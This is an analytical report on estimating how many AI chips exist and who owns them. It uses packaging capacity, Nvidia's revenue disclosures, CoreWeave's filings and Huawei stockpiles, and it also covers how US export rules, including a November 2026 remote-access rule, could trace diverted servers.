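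Epoch AI's revenue model gives 2.54 million Blackwell packages sold through October 2025, compared with Jensen Huang's figure of 3 million.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component database collects industry reports that put it at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. Packaging starts about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so chips sold by the end of October had to start packaging by early September. A straight line between the midpoints of the two ranges gives about 387,000 wafers from January through August. Nvidia used 58.5% of the year's capacity, so at the same share it would have used about 226,000 of these wafers.

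A Blackwell package holds two logic dies of up to about 850 square millimeters and eight memory stacks, each 11 millimeters square. They need a base of roughly 52 by 55 millimeters, and about 16 of those fit on a round 300-millimeter wafer. Epoch AI puts the yield of the older version of CoWoS at 95–99% and that of Blackwell's version somewhat lower. Assuming 90%:

226,000 × 16 × 0.90 = 3.3 million chips.

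Both counts fit under this ceiling, so it can't settle the disagreement. The ceiling is also approximate, because it is based on Nvidia packaging only Blackwells in those months and leaves out the few hundred thousand packaged in late 2024. But it does confirm that Huang's 6 million GPUs were dies, since 6 million packages would have needed about 417,000 wafers, more than TSMC's entire capacity over the eight months.

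The component that sets the lowest ceiling changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity around the turn of 2025, and about 85% later that year. Their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory reached 97% in the last quarter of 2025, largely because Blackwell chips use more of it. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for an H100. The four companies used just 10% of TSMC's advanced logic wafers in 2025, so logic is of little use as a ceiling for them.

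### Where the component check agrees

Epoch AI converts its revenue-based chip counts into packaging wafers and compares the result with other analysts' figures. For Nvidia in 2024 it gets 187,000 wafers, and JP Morgan estimated 192,000. For AMD in 2025 the figures are 55,000 and 52,000. The close agreement is encouraging, but the analysts don't publish their methods and may have started from similar revenue figures.

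The fit is worse for TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that TPU production used 51,000 wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan gave 70,000 for all of Broadcom's chips. Epoch AI's figures imply about 43 TPUs per wafer, so the difference would amount to about 800,000 TPUs, more than a third of its count for that year. Some of the extra wafers may have gone into Meta's chips.

Component evidence gave a better estimate of Trainium2 volume than evidence from buildings did. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million, the same figure Amazon announced a year later.

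Component counts also include chips that the designer has made but not sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Earlier that year, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s after the US government blocked their export to China. Dividing the write-off by the estimated production cost per chip gives 600,000–700,000 chips, matching the range in other reports. A revenue model does not count either group until Nvidia sells the chips.

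### Why Chinese-made chips are the weakest part

Huawei publishes no audited revenue for each Ascend model, and the revenue reported in the press is lower than the chip counts suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) gives $7.5 billion for 2025. At the prices in Epoch AI's database, $15,000 for a 910B and $20,000 for a 910C, 800,000 chips would have brought in $15 billion. Large customers may pay about half those prices, which would be close to what Cambricon charges. Huawei may also have kept many of the chips for itself. Or the count may be too high, since $7.5 billion would pay for only about 400,000 chips at the database prices.

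DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* also points to a lower number. It forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136% more than the year before, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei and Cambricon add up to 910,000 before counting Alibaba, Baidu or Hygon. DIGITIMES may be using a narrower definition. Otherwise, the two sets of numbers are hard to reconcile.

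Component ceilings work poorly for China because Huawei has been using up stockpiles. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. This stockpiling shows up in the component data, where buyers other than the four big US designers took 36% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024 and 15% in the next quarter.

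Epoch AI's estimate of what remained of the memory at the start of 2026 shows how fragile such calculations are:

1. The 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes hold 208 million gigabytes. If Huawei got 80%, it had 166 million.
2. Since late 2024 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. At a packaging yield of 80%, they used up 122 million gigabytes.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

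If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the estimate would drop to 150,000. A 70% yield would also lower it to 150,000, and a 75% yield would lower it to about 215,000. Epoch AI then adds smuggled memory, which it infers from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls "highly speculative". That memory accounts for another 230,000 of the Ascends Epoch AI projects for 2026.

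An error in the Huawei estimate would not change the world total much. Huawei's 530,000 H100e were about 5% of what chipmakers sold worldwide in 2025, so halving that figure would lower the year's total by less than 3%. The error would matter far more to an estimate of China's stock, because Huawei makes most of the accelerators that China produces.

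## Dividing the total among owners and countries

Nvidia doesn't publish a customer list, but it regularly tells investors how much of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers. Epoch AI builds a table of owners by taking the large buyers' combined share from these statements, dividing it among the companies using analysts' estimates, and checking the result against what the companies spent.

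### What the largest customers buy together

| Quarter ending | Share of data-center revenue | Customers covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | About 45% | Cloud providers |
| January 2025 | About 50% | Large cloud providers |
| April 2025 | Just under 50% | Large cloud providers |
| July 2025 | About 50% | Large cloud providers |
| January 2026 | Slightly over 50% | "Top five cloud providers and hyperscalers" |
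| April 2026 | 50% ($37.9 billion of $75.2 billion) | "Hyperscale" |
| October 2026 | 56% ($60.1 billion of $107.6 billion) | "Hyperscale" |

The joint share of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta fell between mid-2025 and January 2026, although the percentages look steady. The mid-2025 figure covers only the first four, which Epoch AI calls "large cloud providers". It excludes Meta, which has no cloud division, and adding Meta's purchases would raise it to about 60%. The January 2026 figure already includes Meta.

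The last two rows use a revenue line that Nvidia introduced in 2026 for public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, a group that should include Meta. The October figures come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The April figures come from Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which also recalculates some earlier quarters. In the recalculated figures for April 2025, the new group accounts for $17.6 billion of $39.1 billion, or 45%, but Nvidia said at the time that the large cloud providers alone accounted for just under 50%.

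Perhaps the older category included neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which would now fall under a separate line for AI clouds. In that case, Epoch AI's company shares for 2025, which total nearly 60%, are too high for at least that quarter. Epoch AI set these shares before Nvidia published the new line. For January 2026, the new line gives 54%, close to the 53% Epoch AI had chosen.

### From the group to single companies

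Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025. That total includes gaming chips, which cloud companies don't buy, so Epoch AI divides each share by 0.88, the fraction of Nvidia's revenue that came from data centers at the time. Omdia estimated how many Hopper chips each company bought in 2024. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) reported most of these counts.

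| Company | Bloomberg: share of total revenue | Omdia: Hoppers bought in 2024 | Omdia's counts scaled to 45% | Epoch AI: share of data-center revenue, 2024 | Same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18.2% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 4.7% | 5% | 7–8% |

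Epoch AI uses Omdia's counts only for the proportions between the five companies. It scales the companies' shares to add up to 45% of Nvidia's total revenue, a level it takes from Bloomberg with an allowance for Oracle.

Omdia also credits ByteDance and Tencent with about 230,000 Hoppers each, slightly more than Meta. According to heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators*, these were H800s and H20s, the slower models for China. If ByteDance's chips were all H20s, it bought about 35,000 H100e of computing power, compared with about 224,000 for Meta. Ranking companies by number of chips can therefore place one above another that bought six times as much computing power.

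Capital spending is a useful check on the estimated shares of Nvidia's data-center revenue that come from Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. Meta expected to spend $38–40 billion in 2024 and spent $72 billion in 2025. If its share of Nvidia's revenue were 11% in both years, that would be $12.7 billion in fiscal 2025 and $21.3 billion in fiscal 2026. The portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would then have fallen from about 33% to 30% during an AI building boom, which seems unlikely. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to 13% in the second year, which brings that portion to 35%. Microsoft's 21% share comes to about $41 billion, or 37% of the $110 billion it spent in 2025.

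The check is loose. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from the two companies' budgets, it got 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft.

The check hardly works for Amazon and Google, because Amazon also builds warehouses and Google also builds data centers for TPUs. Better evidence is a press report that both had placed orders of at least $10 billion for Blackwell racks, or about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for 2025. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, which would suggest a share of about 6%, but Epoch AI uses 7–8% because Oracle leases its buildings and spends the "vast majority" of its budget on equipment.

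Each of these estimates is a share multiplied by the same uncertain total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore warns against comparing two companies by their intervals. If Nvidia sold 10% more chips than estimated, Microsoft and Meta would both own 10% more, so their intervals can overlap even when Microsoft is clearly ahead.

### Correcting for discounts

The largest buyers pay less per chip, so their share of chips is a little higher than their share of revenue. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less than neoclouds for Hopper and Blackwell servers. Let *h* be the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* their discount. If everyone else pays a full price *p*, the average price is

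h × p × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p × (1 − h×d).

Hyperscalers pay p × (1 − d). Dividing the average price by theirs gives the number of chips they get for each chip that the same money would buy at the average price:

**(1 − h×d) ÷ (1 − d)**

With h = 0.5 and d = 0.05, the factor is 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.026. With d = 0.10, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056. At an average price of $30,000, $10 billion buys 333,000 chips. The correction raises this to 342,000 if d = 0.05 and 352,000 if d = 0.10.

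In this formula, *h* is a share of chips, but Nvidia discloses a share of revenue. Redoing the algebra with the revenue share lowers the second factor to 1.053 and leaves the first at 1.026, so treating one share as the other makes little difference. The whole correction is small compared with the choice between 11% and 13% for Meta, which changes Meta's count by 18%.

### Testing the shares on Meta

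Meta is one of the few buyers to have published a number. In January 2024 it announced a plan that Epoch AI interprets as buying about 340,000 Hoppers that year. Omdia's count of 224,000 is a third lower. The revenue method gives about 305,000, which is 11% of the 2.67 million H100s and H200s in Epoch AI's entries for 2024, increased by 4% to account for the discount.

Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan, and it may have bought fewer chips. Omdia may have counted only part of the year, since its figures came out in mid-December and its total for Nvidia is well below Epoch AI's. The plan may also have described the total Meta would own, not what it would buy that year. According to press reports, Meta aimed to own about 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, and outside estimates put its holdings at about 150,000 a year earlier. It would then have needed only about 200,000 more, which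 is close to Omdia's count. This seems the most likely explanation because it doesn't require anyone to have missed a target or miscounted. But it would mean that the revenue method overstates Meta's purchases by about a third.

The explanations have different consequences for the other companies:

- If Omdia undercounted all five by the same proportion, they bought 1.8 million Hoppers, or 68% of the H100s and H200s sold that year. Nvidia's statements leave room for about 60% at most, so a partial year can explain only some of the gap.
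- If Omdia undercounted only Meta, correcting the error raises Meta's scaled share from 8.4% to 11.6%. The five must still add up to 45%, so Microsoft's falls from 18.2% to 16.6%.
- If the plan was for a stock, Omdia's other counts can stand as they are.

### Counting CoreWeave's chips from its filing

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, gave much better evidence in its March 2025 IPO filing, which states how many GPUs it was running and how much power capacity it had at the end of each year. Epoch AI assumes this capacity covers computing equipment but not cooling.

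| End of | GPUs | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |

In 2024 CoreWeave therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW:

290,000,000 watts ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 watts per added GPU.

Nearly all the added GPUs must have been H100s or H200s, because CoreWeave deployed no Blackwells until early 2025. Each draws up to 700 watts, and processors, networking and other equipment use the rest of the power per GPU. Server specifications imply a total of 1,454 watts per GPU, only 1% less.

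Epoch AI also applies the figure of 1,472 watts per H100 to 2023. If CoreWeave retired half of its 2022 fleet that year, it installed about 65 MW of new equipment, enough for 44,200 H100s. The GPU counts give a similar number under that assumption, since subtracting the 8,500 older GPUs still running from the total of 53,000 leaves 44,500.

For 2025, CoreWeave reported its power capacity, which reached 850 MW, but not its number of GPUs. The added 490 MW could power 333,000 H100s but only 217,000 B300s, which need about 2,258 watts each, including their share of the server's power. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of GPUs as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them one quarter later, with the delay shrinking to about five weeks by the end of the year. This gives an estimate of 247,000 added GPUs, with a 90% interval of 237,000 to 258,000. The interval is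 narrow partly because it doesn't account for the possibility that CoreWeave bought an unusual mix.

That gives CoreWeave about 497,000 running GPUs at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e. Renting them out 80% of the time, at $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell, would have brought in about $4.9 billion over the year, compared with the company's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

CoreWeave also owned GPUs that did not yet have power. Epoch AI estimates that there were 79,000 of these, which would raise the total to 576,000, but it gives the total as about 520,000. The 79,000 appears to be the number CoreWeave was expected to add in the whole first quarter of 2026. By Epoch AI's reasoning, CoreWeave would have bought only about 40% of them, or about 32,000, by New Year. That would bring the total to 529,000, which is within Epoch AI's interval of 507,000 to 534,000.

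CoreWeave's fleet has probably grown faster since then than Epoch AI projected. Epoch AI assumed a 2026 budget of $30–35 billion, but CoreWeave now plans to spend $37–39 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*.

The filing also shows that the published versions of Omdia's ranking are incomplete. CoreWeave's 197,000 new GPUs in 2024 put it level with Amazon, but neither Confino nor the trade publication DCD lists it. DCD does include about 200,000 for xAI and Tesla together.

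### Direct and indirect customers

Nvidia's accounts also give the revenue shares of its largest customers, without naming them. In the quarter to April 2026, three customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of revenue. These are direct customers, a group that includes server makers and distributors as well as cloud companies. Companies that buy through them are indirect customers, so the combined 54% does not measure the hyperscalers' share, although it is close to their half.

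The three direct customers can't be the same group as the buyers in the Hyperscale line, because they paid Nvidia about $44 billion in that quarter and the Hyperscale line was $38 billion. At least $6 billion of what they bought was therefore for someone else. The direct customers' shares also vary between periods. For the first half of the fiscal year they were 16%, 15% and 13%, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*.

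For indirect customers, Nvidia relies on estimates based on purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's statements about hyperscalers presumably rest on the same estimates. Nvidia has the best data, but these statements are still informed guesses because it doesn't measure who ends up with the chips.

### Why a billing address doesn't locate a chip

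Suppose an American cloud company pays for GPUs through its Singapore office. Nvidia ships them to a server maker in Taiwan, and the cloud company installs the finished servers in Malaysia. The sale would be counted under Singapore by billing address, Taiwan by shipping address and the United States by headquarters, even though the chips are in Malaysia.

Until 2025 Nvidia reported revenue by billing address. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 put 18% of revenue, almost $24 billion, under Singapore, but added that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue because customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices. Treating billing addresses as shipping destinations would therefore wrongly place more than $20 billion of hardware in Singapore. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that over 99% of the data-center compute revenue billed to Singapore was for customers based in the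 United States.

Nvidia switched to customers' headquarters in the quarter to October 2025 and recalculated earlier years. TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) describes the older basis as shipping destination, but on that basis Singapore could not have reached 18%. In the new table Singapore has no row at all:

| Customer's headquarters | Quarter to April 2025 | Quarter to April 2026 |
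|---|---|---|
| United States | $25.7 billion (58%) | $63.8 billion (78%) |
| Taiwan | $7.6 billion (17%) | $12.0 billion (15%) |
| China, including Hong Kong | $9.7 billion (22%) | $4.6 billion (6%) |
| Other | $1.1 billion (2%) | $1.3 billion (2%) |

The new basis removes the Singapore distortion but introduces others. A server that Supermicro sells to a Malaysian company now counts as American, and so does a chip that Microsoft buys directly from Nvidia and installs in Europe. The same chip counts as Taiwanese if Microsoft gets it through a Taiwanese server maker. Nvidia reports that customers outside the United States accounted for 48% of revenue in fiscal 2024 and 31% in fiscal 2026. This share could have fallen without any change in where the chips went, for example if American companies bought more of their hardware directly and less through Taiwanese server makers.

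About 20% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue came from customers headquartered in Taiwan. Nvidia traces 76% of these customers' data-center purchases to end customers in the United States and Europe. It doesn't give the end customers' countries for the remaining purchases, which total roughly $10 billion.

The row for China doesn't show how many accelerators are in China either. It lists $4.6 billion for the quarter to April 2026, when Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-center products there. The revenue may have come from PC chips, or from accelerators that Chinese server makers such as Lenovo bought for customers elsewhere. A year earlier, Hopper sales to China made up less than half of the row's total.

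Epoch AI estimates Chinese ownership from sales of particular chip models. It assigns the A800, H800 and H20 to Chinese customers, along with 10–20% of the A100s sold before export controls began in 2022. Its median estimate is 400,000 H100e of official purchases, which excludes smuggled chips. The assignment is imperfect because Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

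Epoch AI doesn't try to place other owners' chips by country in its ownership data. It estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and its separate customs-based estimate puts 72% of the power added since 2022 in the United States. The similarity is a coincidence, and the ownership share can't be used to infer location. Hyperscalers run many data centers abroad, and neoclouds own many of the chips in the United States.

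### The quarter that has no named owner

Most chips from other designers are easy to assign. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs through 2025 to Google, all Trainiums to Amazon, and all of Huawei's Ascends to Chinese companies as a group. For AMD it relies on Omdia, which estimated that Meta bought 173,000 MI300 accelerators in 2024 and Microsoft 96,000. Epoch AI can't assign all TPUs to Google in 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of them for itself. It expects Anthropic to own 10–20% of that year's TPU production.

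Nvidia has many more customers. Its chips made up about two-thirds of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or roughly 13.3 million. Epoch AI's estimates divide them approximately as follows:

| Owner | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 8.0 million | 60% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 6% |
| xAI, from the capacity of its data centers | 0.55 million | 4% |
| Chinese customers, official purchases | 0.4 million | 3% |
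| Everyone else | 3.5 million | 26% |

Dozens of neoclouds may own most of the last row. Nvidia has said that "sovereign AI", its name for projects that build up a country's own AI capacity, brought in 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025, and that the main customers were based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Private companies, including some neoclouds, own many of these projects, so adding sovereign AI to neoclouds would count some chips twice. Tesla, one of the few other owners to publish a figure, reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025, about 3% of the row.

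The 3.5 million is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total, so it includes all their errors. If the hyperscalers own 55% of Nvidia's computing power instead of 60%, the remainder grows by almost a fifth. It also includes the smuggled chips, most of which seem to have passed through server makers and small Asian cloud companies. The rows based on Nvidia's sales include some chips that had not yet reached their owners, because Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to the server maker. The xAI row is probably too low, because it is based on running capacity and tends to miss chips that xAI has received but not yet switched on.

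Nvidia's accounts will not reduce this remainder much, because US accounting rules require a company to disclose a customer, even anonymously, only if that customer accounts for at least 10% of its revenue. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so the threshold was $11.6 billion. A buyer could have bought about 260,000 Blackwells at $44,000 each in those three months without appearing in the accounts.

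## Tracing machines through server makers and resellers

A buyer too small to appear in Nvidia's accounts still appears in its server vendor's records. Server makers know more about individual machines than Nvidia does, but their direct knowledge usually ends with the first sale. After that, tracing a machine depends on resellers, who have less reason to keep detailed records and occasionally have an incentive not to.

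### What the maker knows about a machine

A server starts as an order with a customer, a configuration and an address. The factory turns the configuration into a parts list, builds the machine, gives it a serial number and tests it. Each step produces data, but outsiders can confirm only some of it:

| Field | Why a maker needs it | Public evidence that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Order, price and ship-to address | Billing and delivery | None needed, since no company could sell servers without them |
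| Parts list | Repairs and spare parts | Dell and HPE have lookup pages for parts |
| Serial number of the server | Warranty and support | Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Nvidia all ask customers for it |
| Serial numbers of the GPUs | Returning faulty modules to Nvidia | Indirect |
| Test results | Quality control | Indirect |
| Declared end user | Export checks and discounts | Dell and HPE ask resellers for it in some sales |

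Customers who enter a server's Service Tag, Dell's name for its serial number, on Dell's support site can see the machine's original configuration by part number and quantity. For an H100 server, this would confirm that it left the factory with eight GPUs, but it wouldn't identify the individual GPUs.

The evidence for GPU serial numbers is less direct. Dell and HPE both offer a factory-signed certificate that identifies a server's components, so the customer can check on delivery whether any have been swapped. To issue one, the factory has to read component identities during the build, but that doesn't prove it stores GPU serials for every machine, including those sold without a certificate. Collecting them would be easy, because Nvidia's management software displays the serial number of each data-center GPU in a running server, and a maker could save these during the final test. But none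 of the four companies publishes the layout of its factory database, so outsiders can't confirm whether it includes GPU serials or how long it keeps them.

The declared end user is the least reliable field because the maker usually learns it from the buyer. Dell and HPE offer resellers better prices for registering a deal in advance, which involves naming the customer, but a reseller who plans to divert the servers can name a plausible cloud company instead.

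### Branded makers, contract builders and distributors

Branded makers such as Dell, HPE and Supermicro support their machines after the sale, so they need a record of each one. A maker that sells directly knows which GPUs are in the server and where it went, but one that sells through a distributor may have only the distributor's information about the customer.

Contract builders such as Quanta and Wiwynn probably have the best records for tracing machines. They build to a hyperscaler's design and often deliver complete racks directly to it. The hyperscaler normally wants a list of serial numbers with each rack, because its staff have to log the machines on arrival. Some hyperscalers buy the GPUs from Nvidia themselves and lend them to the builder for assembly. The builder's invoice then leaves out the GPUs, but its build record should still include them.

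The five hyperscalers own about 60% of the computing power of all Nvidia's chips, so much of the installed base has a short and probably well-documented history. Unfortunately, the ownership of these chips is also the least in doubt.

Distributors mostly handle closed boxes. A distributor needs the model, the quantity and the price to get paid. Scanning the serial number on each carton helps with returns and stock control, but a small reseller that passes 16 servers to one customer can manage without it. There are no public figures on how many resellers scan serial numbers.

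Servers have also gone missing in these channels. TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions* relayed a Reuters report that Chinese universities and research centers had obtained Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte servers through resellers. Chinese procurement notices can reveal such purchases. For example, the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists a contract at Minzu University of China for a facial-recognition server. A notice like this identifies the final buyer, but if it lacks a serial number, the maker can't look up the machine and an investigator has to work backward from one reseller to the next.

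### One trace, with invented data

CNAS found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and many listings on such sites included photos. Suppose that one photo shows a GPU's serial number. Every name and number in this table is invented:

| Step | Record | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maker's build record | GPU-0417 is one of eight in server SRV-2291, built in May 2024 |
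| 2 | Maker's order | The server belongs to an order for 40, and the declared end user is Cloud C in Johor, Malaysia |
| 3 | Maker's invoice | Distributor D in Singapore paid for all 40 |
| 4 | Distributor's stock file | D sold 24 servers to Cloud C and 16 to Reseller R, including SRV-2291 |
| 5 | Reseller's invoice | R sold its 16 servers to Company X in Hong Kong |

Of the 320 GPUs in the order, 128 went somewhere other than Johor. An investigator who stopped after step 2 would place all 320 there.

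Step 4 works only if D kept serial numbers. If D recorded only quantities, the investigator can infer only a 60% chance that SRV-2291 went to Cloud C and a 40% chance that it went to R. Finding the GPU in a Chinese listing makes R the more likely route, but doesn't rule out that Cloud C resold it. The quantities are still useful because they show that the declared end user received only 24 servers, and they identify R.

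The same trace can run forward, from a list of all the machines a maker sold to a distributor. An inventory requires this forward trace because most chips never appear in a photo.

### How the traceable share falls

The invented server changed hands three times on its way to Company X: from the maker to D, from D to R, and from R to X. If a hand-off preserves the link between a serial number and its next holder with probability *p*, and the hand-offs are independent, the share of machines still traceable after *n* hand-offs is

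**traceable share = pⁿ**

For 1,000 machines this gives:

| Hand-offs | Still traceable if p = 90% | Still traceable if p = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 700 |
| 2 | 810 | 490 |
| 3 | 729 | 343 |

If each seller preserves 90% of the links, investigators can trace 73% of the machines after three hand-offs. If each preserves 70%, they can trace only 34%. Both rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one. To keep 90% of machines traceable through three sales, each seller would have to preserve about 96.5% of the links. One careless seller can greatly reduce the share that investigators can trace. If two sellers preserve 90% of the links and a third preserves 30%, only 24% of the machines remain traceable.

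Most chips don't pass through three sellers. If 60% of machines reach their owner after one hand-off and the rest after three, the traceable share is 83% when each hand-off has a 90% chance of being traced, and 56% when that chance is 70%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. If careful companies mostly deal with other careful companies, the losses fall on the same machines, and more machines remain traceable than the formula predicts. Diverted machines are also the most likely to lose their records, which is a more serious problem for enforcement. Suppose that smugglers divert 50 of the 1,000 machines and destroy every record of them, while each hand-off of the other 950 preserves 90% of the links. Investigators could then trace 693 machines after three hand-offs. The overall traceable share falls only from 73% to 69%, even though investigators can't trace any smuggled machine to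 its user. A high traceable share is therefore weak evidence that little smuggling took place.

A broken trail still shows the last known holder. If many trails end at one distributor, that distributor is an obvious place to look next.

Complete sales records can also mislead. In its model of smuggling, CNAS distinguishes shell companies, which buy small lots from resellers, from working cloud companies that act as fronts. The fronts buy large volumes directly from server builders or chipmakers, then re-export some of the chips. A maker's records of such a sale could accurately list a real customer and data center and still give the wrong location for chips re-exported a month later.

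### Who can demand the records

US export law gives the government several ways to get these files. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, require exporters to keep documents about each transaction, such as contracts, invoices and correspondence. Exporters must generally keep them for five years from the export or from any later re-export or diversion that they know about. A seller that exported an A100 in June 2021 could therefore lawfully discard its file in June 2026, and the earliest H100 files reach that point in late 2027. Once BIS has asked for a record, the company must keep it even if the five years run out.

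The record-keeping duty has two gaps for tracing. First, it has mostly required companies to keep the documents they already have, not to record serial numbers for chips. Firearms exporters, by contrast, must keep serial numbers. Second, because the duty covers exports, it does little to help trace chips that went from an American factory or warehouse to an American data center.

BIS can issue subpoenas under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and prosecutors can get them from a grand jury. A subpoena can demand a server's whole build record, including GPU serial numbers if the server maker saved them. Subpoenas suit investigations of particular sales better than a count of the whole installed base.

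A mandatory industry survey looks more suitable for a count. The Defense Production Act lets BIS require companies to answer questions about the industries that national defense relies on, and it protects confidential answers. BIS could use a survey to ask every server maker under US jurisdiction for the serial numbers and first customers of all accelerator servers it has sold since 2022, including sales within the United States. The closest precedent is a September 2024 proposal to require quarterly reports from companies with very large computing clusters. BIS had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

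The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also require information as a condition of a license. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers exports of H200-class chips to China, calls for checks on the customer, a list of remote end users and third-party testing of every shipment. The testing is particularly useful for tracing machines because an independent laboratory could record each unit's serial number before it leaves. These conditions apply only to sellers who apply for a license, so they provide no information about chips smuggled without one.

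An agency that can collect records may still lack the staff to use them. CNAS put BIS's annual budget for export enforcement at about $55 million in 2025, less than half of what smugglers probably earned from three reported cases.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gained another source of records on November 19, 2026, when its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect. According to the announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting computing power in third countries. Tracing chips isn't its main purpose.

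Summaries of the rule differ on important points. The rule covers data centers "wherever located" if they serve companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The summary introducing *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead puts the data centers themselves in embargoed countries. BIS requires a license for this remote access and will review applications case by case, but a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), describes a rule to "block" it. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

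The license requirement applies when a seller knows that the chips will go to a data center providing a "significant" amount of computing power to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is

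12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s.

That is about 95 eight-GPU servers. The threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese and other covered customers can use, not the size of the data center, and it includes their combined access across sites that work as one network.

Unusually, the rule also covers some chips that are already installed. Data centers that were providing this much computing power to covered customers before publication must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." A Malaysian operator that has rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company since 2024 would have to apply, which would put those chips on file with BIS for the first time. An operator that rents out 700, or serves only Malaysian customers, would not have to apply under this provision.

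Some operators may dispute the duty. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

New sales will leave better records. The rule requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt only if the seller files reports on the transactions. These reports could show where American companies install chips abroad, which Nvidia's accounts don't. They will be more useful if they identify individual machines and sites rather than only quantities.

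Sellers also have to find out who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. This builds on an existing duty. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that sales to a company with a Chinese parent have required a license since November 2023, even if the company itself is elsewhere. So a server maker should already have had ownership information on file for many foreign customers, although a new front company can make that information useless. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that under the May guidance, bona fide data center operators could, until further notice, keep using and servicing chips they had already installed.

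### Where US reach ends

US export rules apply to advanced chips around the world because the chips' designs or manufacture rely on US technology. A Malaysian company that re-exports an H100 has duties under the EAR, much as a Texan company does. But a US court has little power over a company with no staff, property or business in the United States, so getting its records usually takes cooperation from the company or its government.

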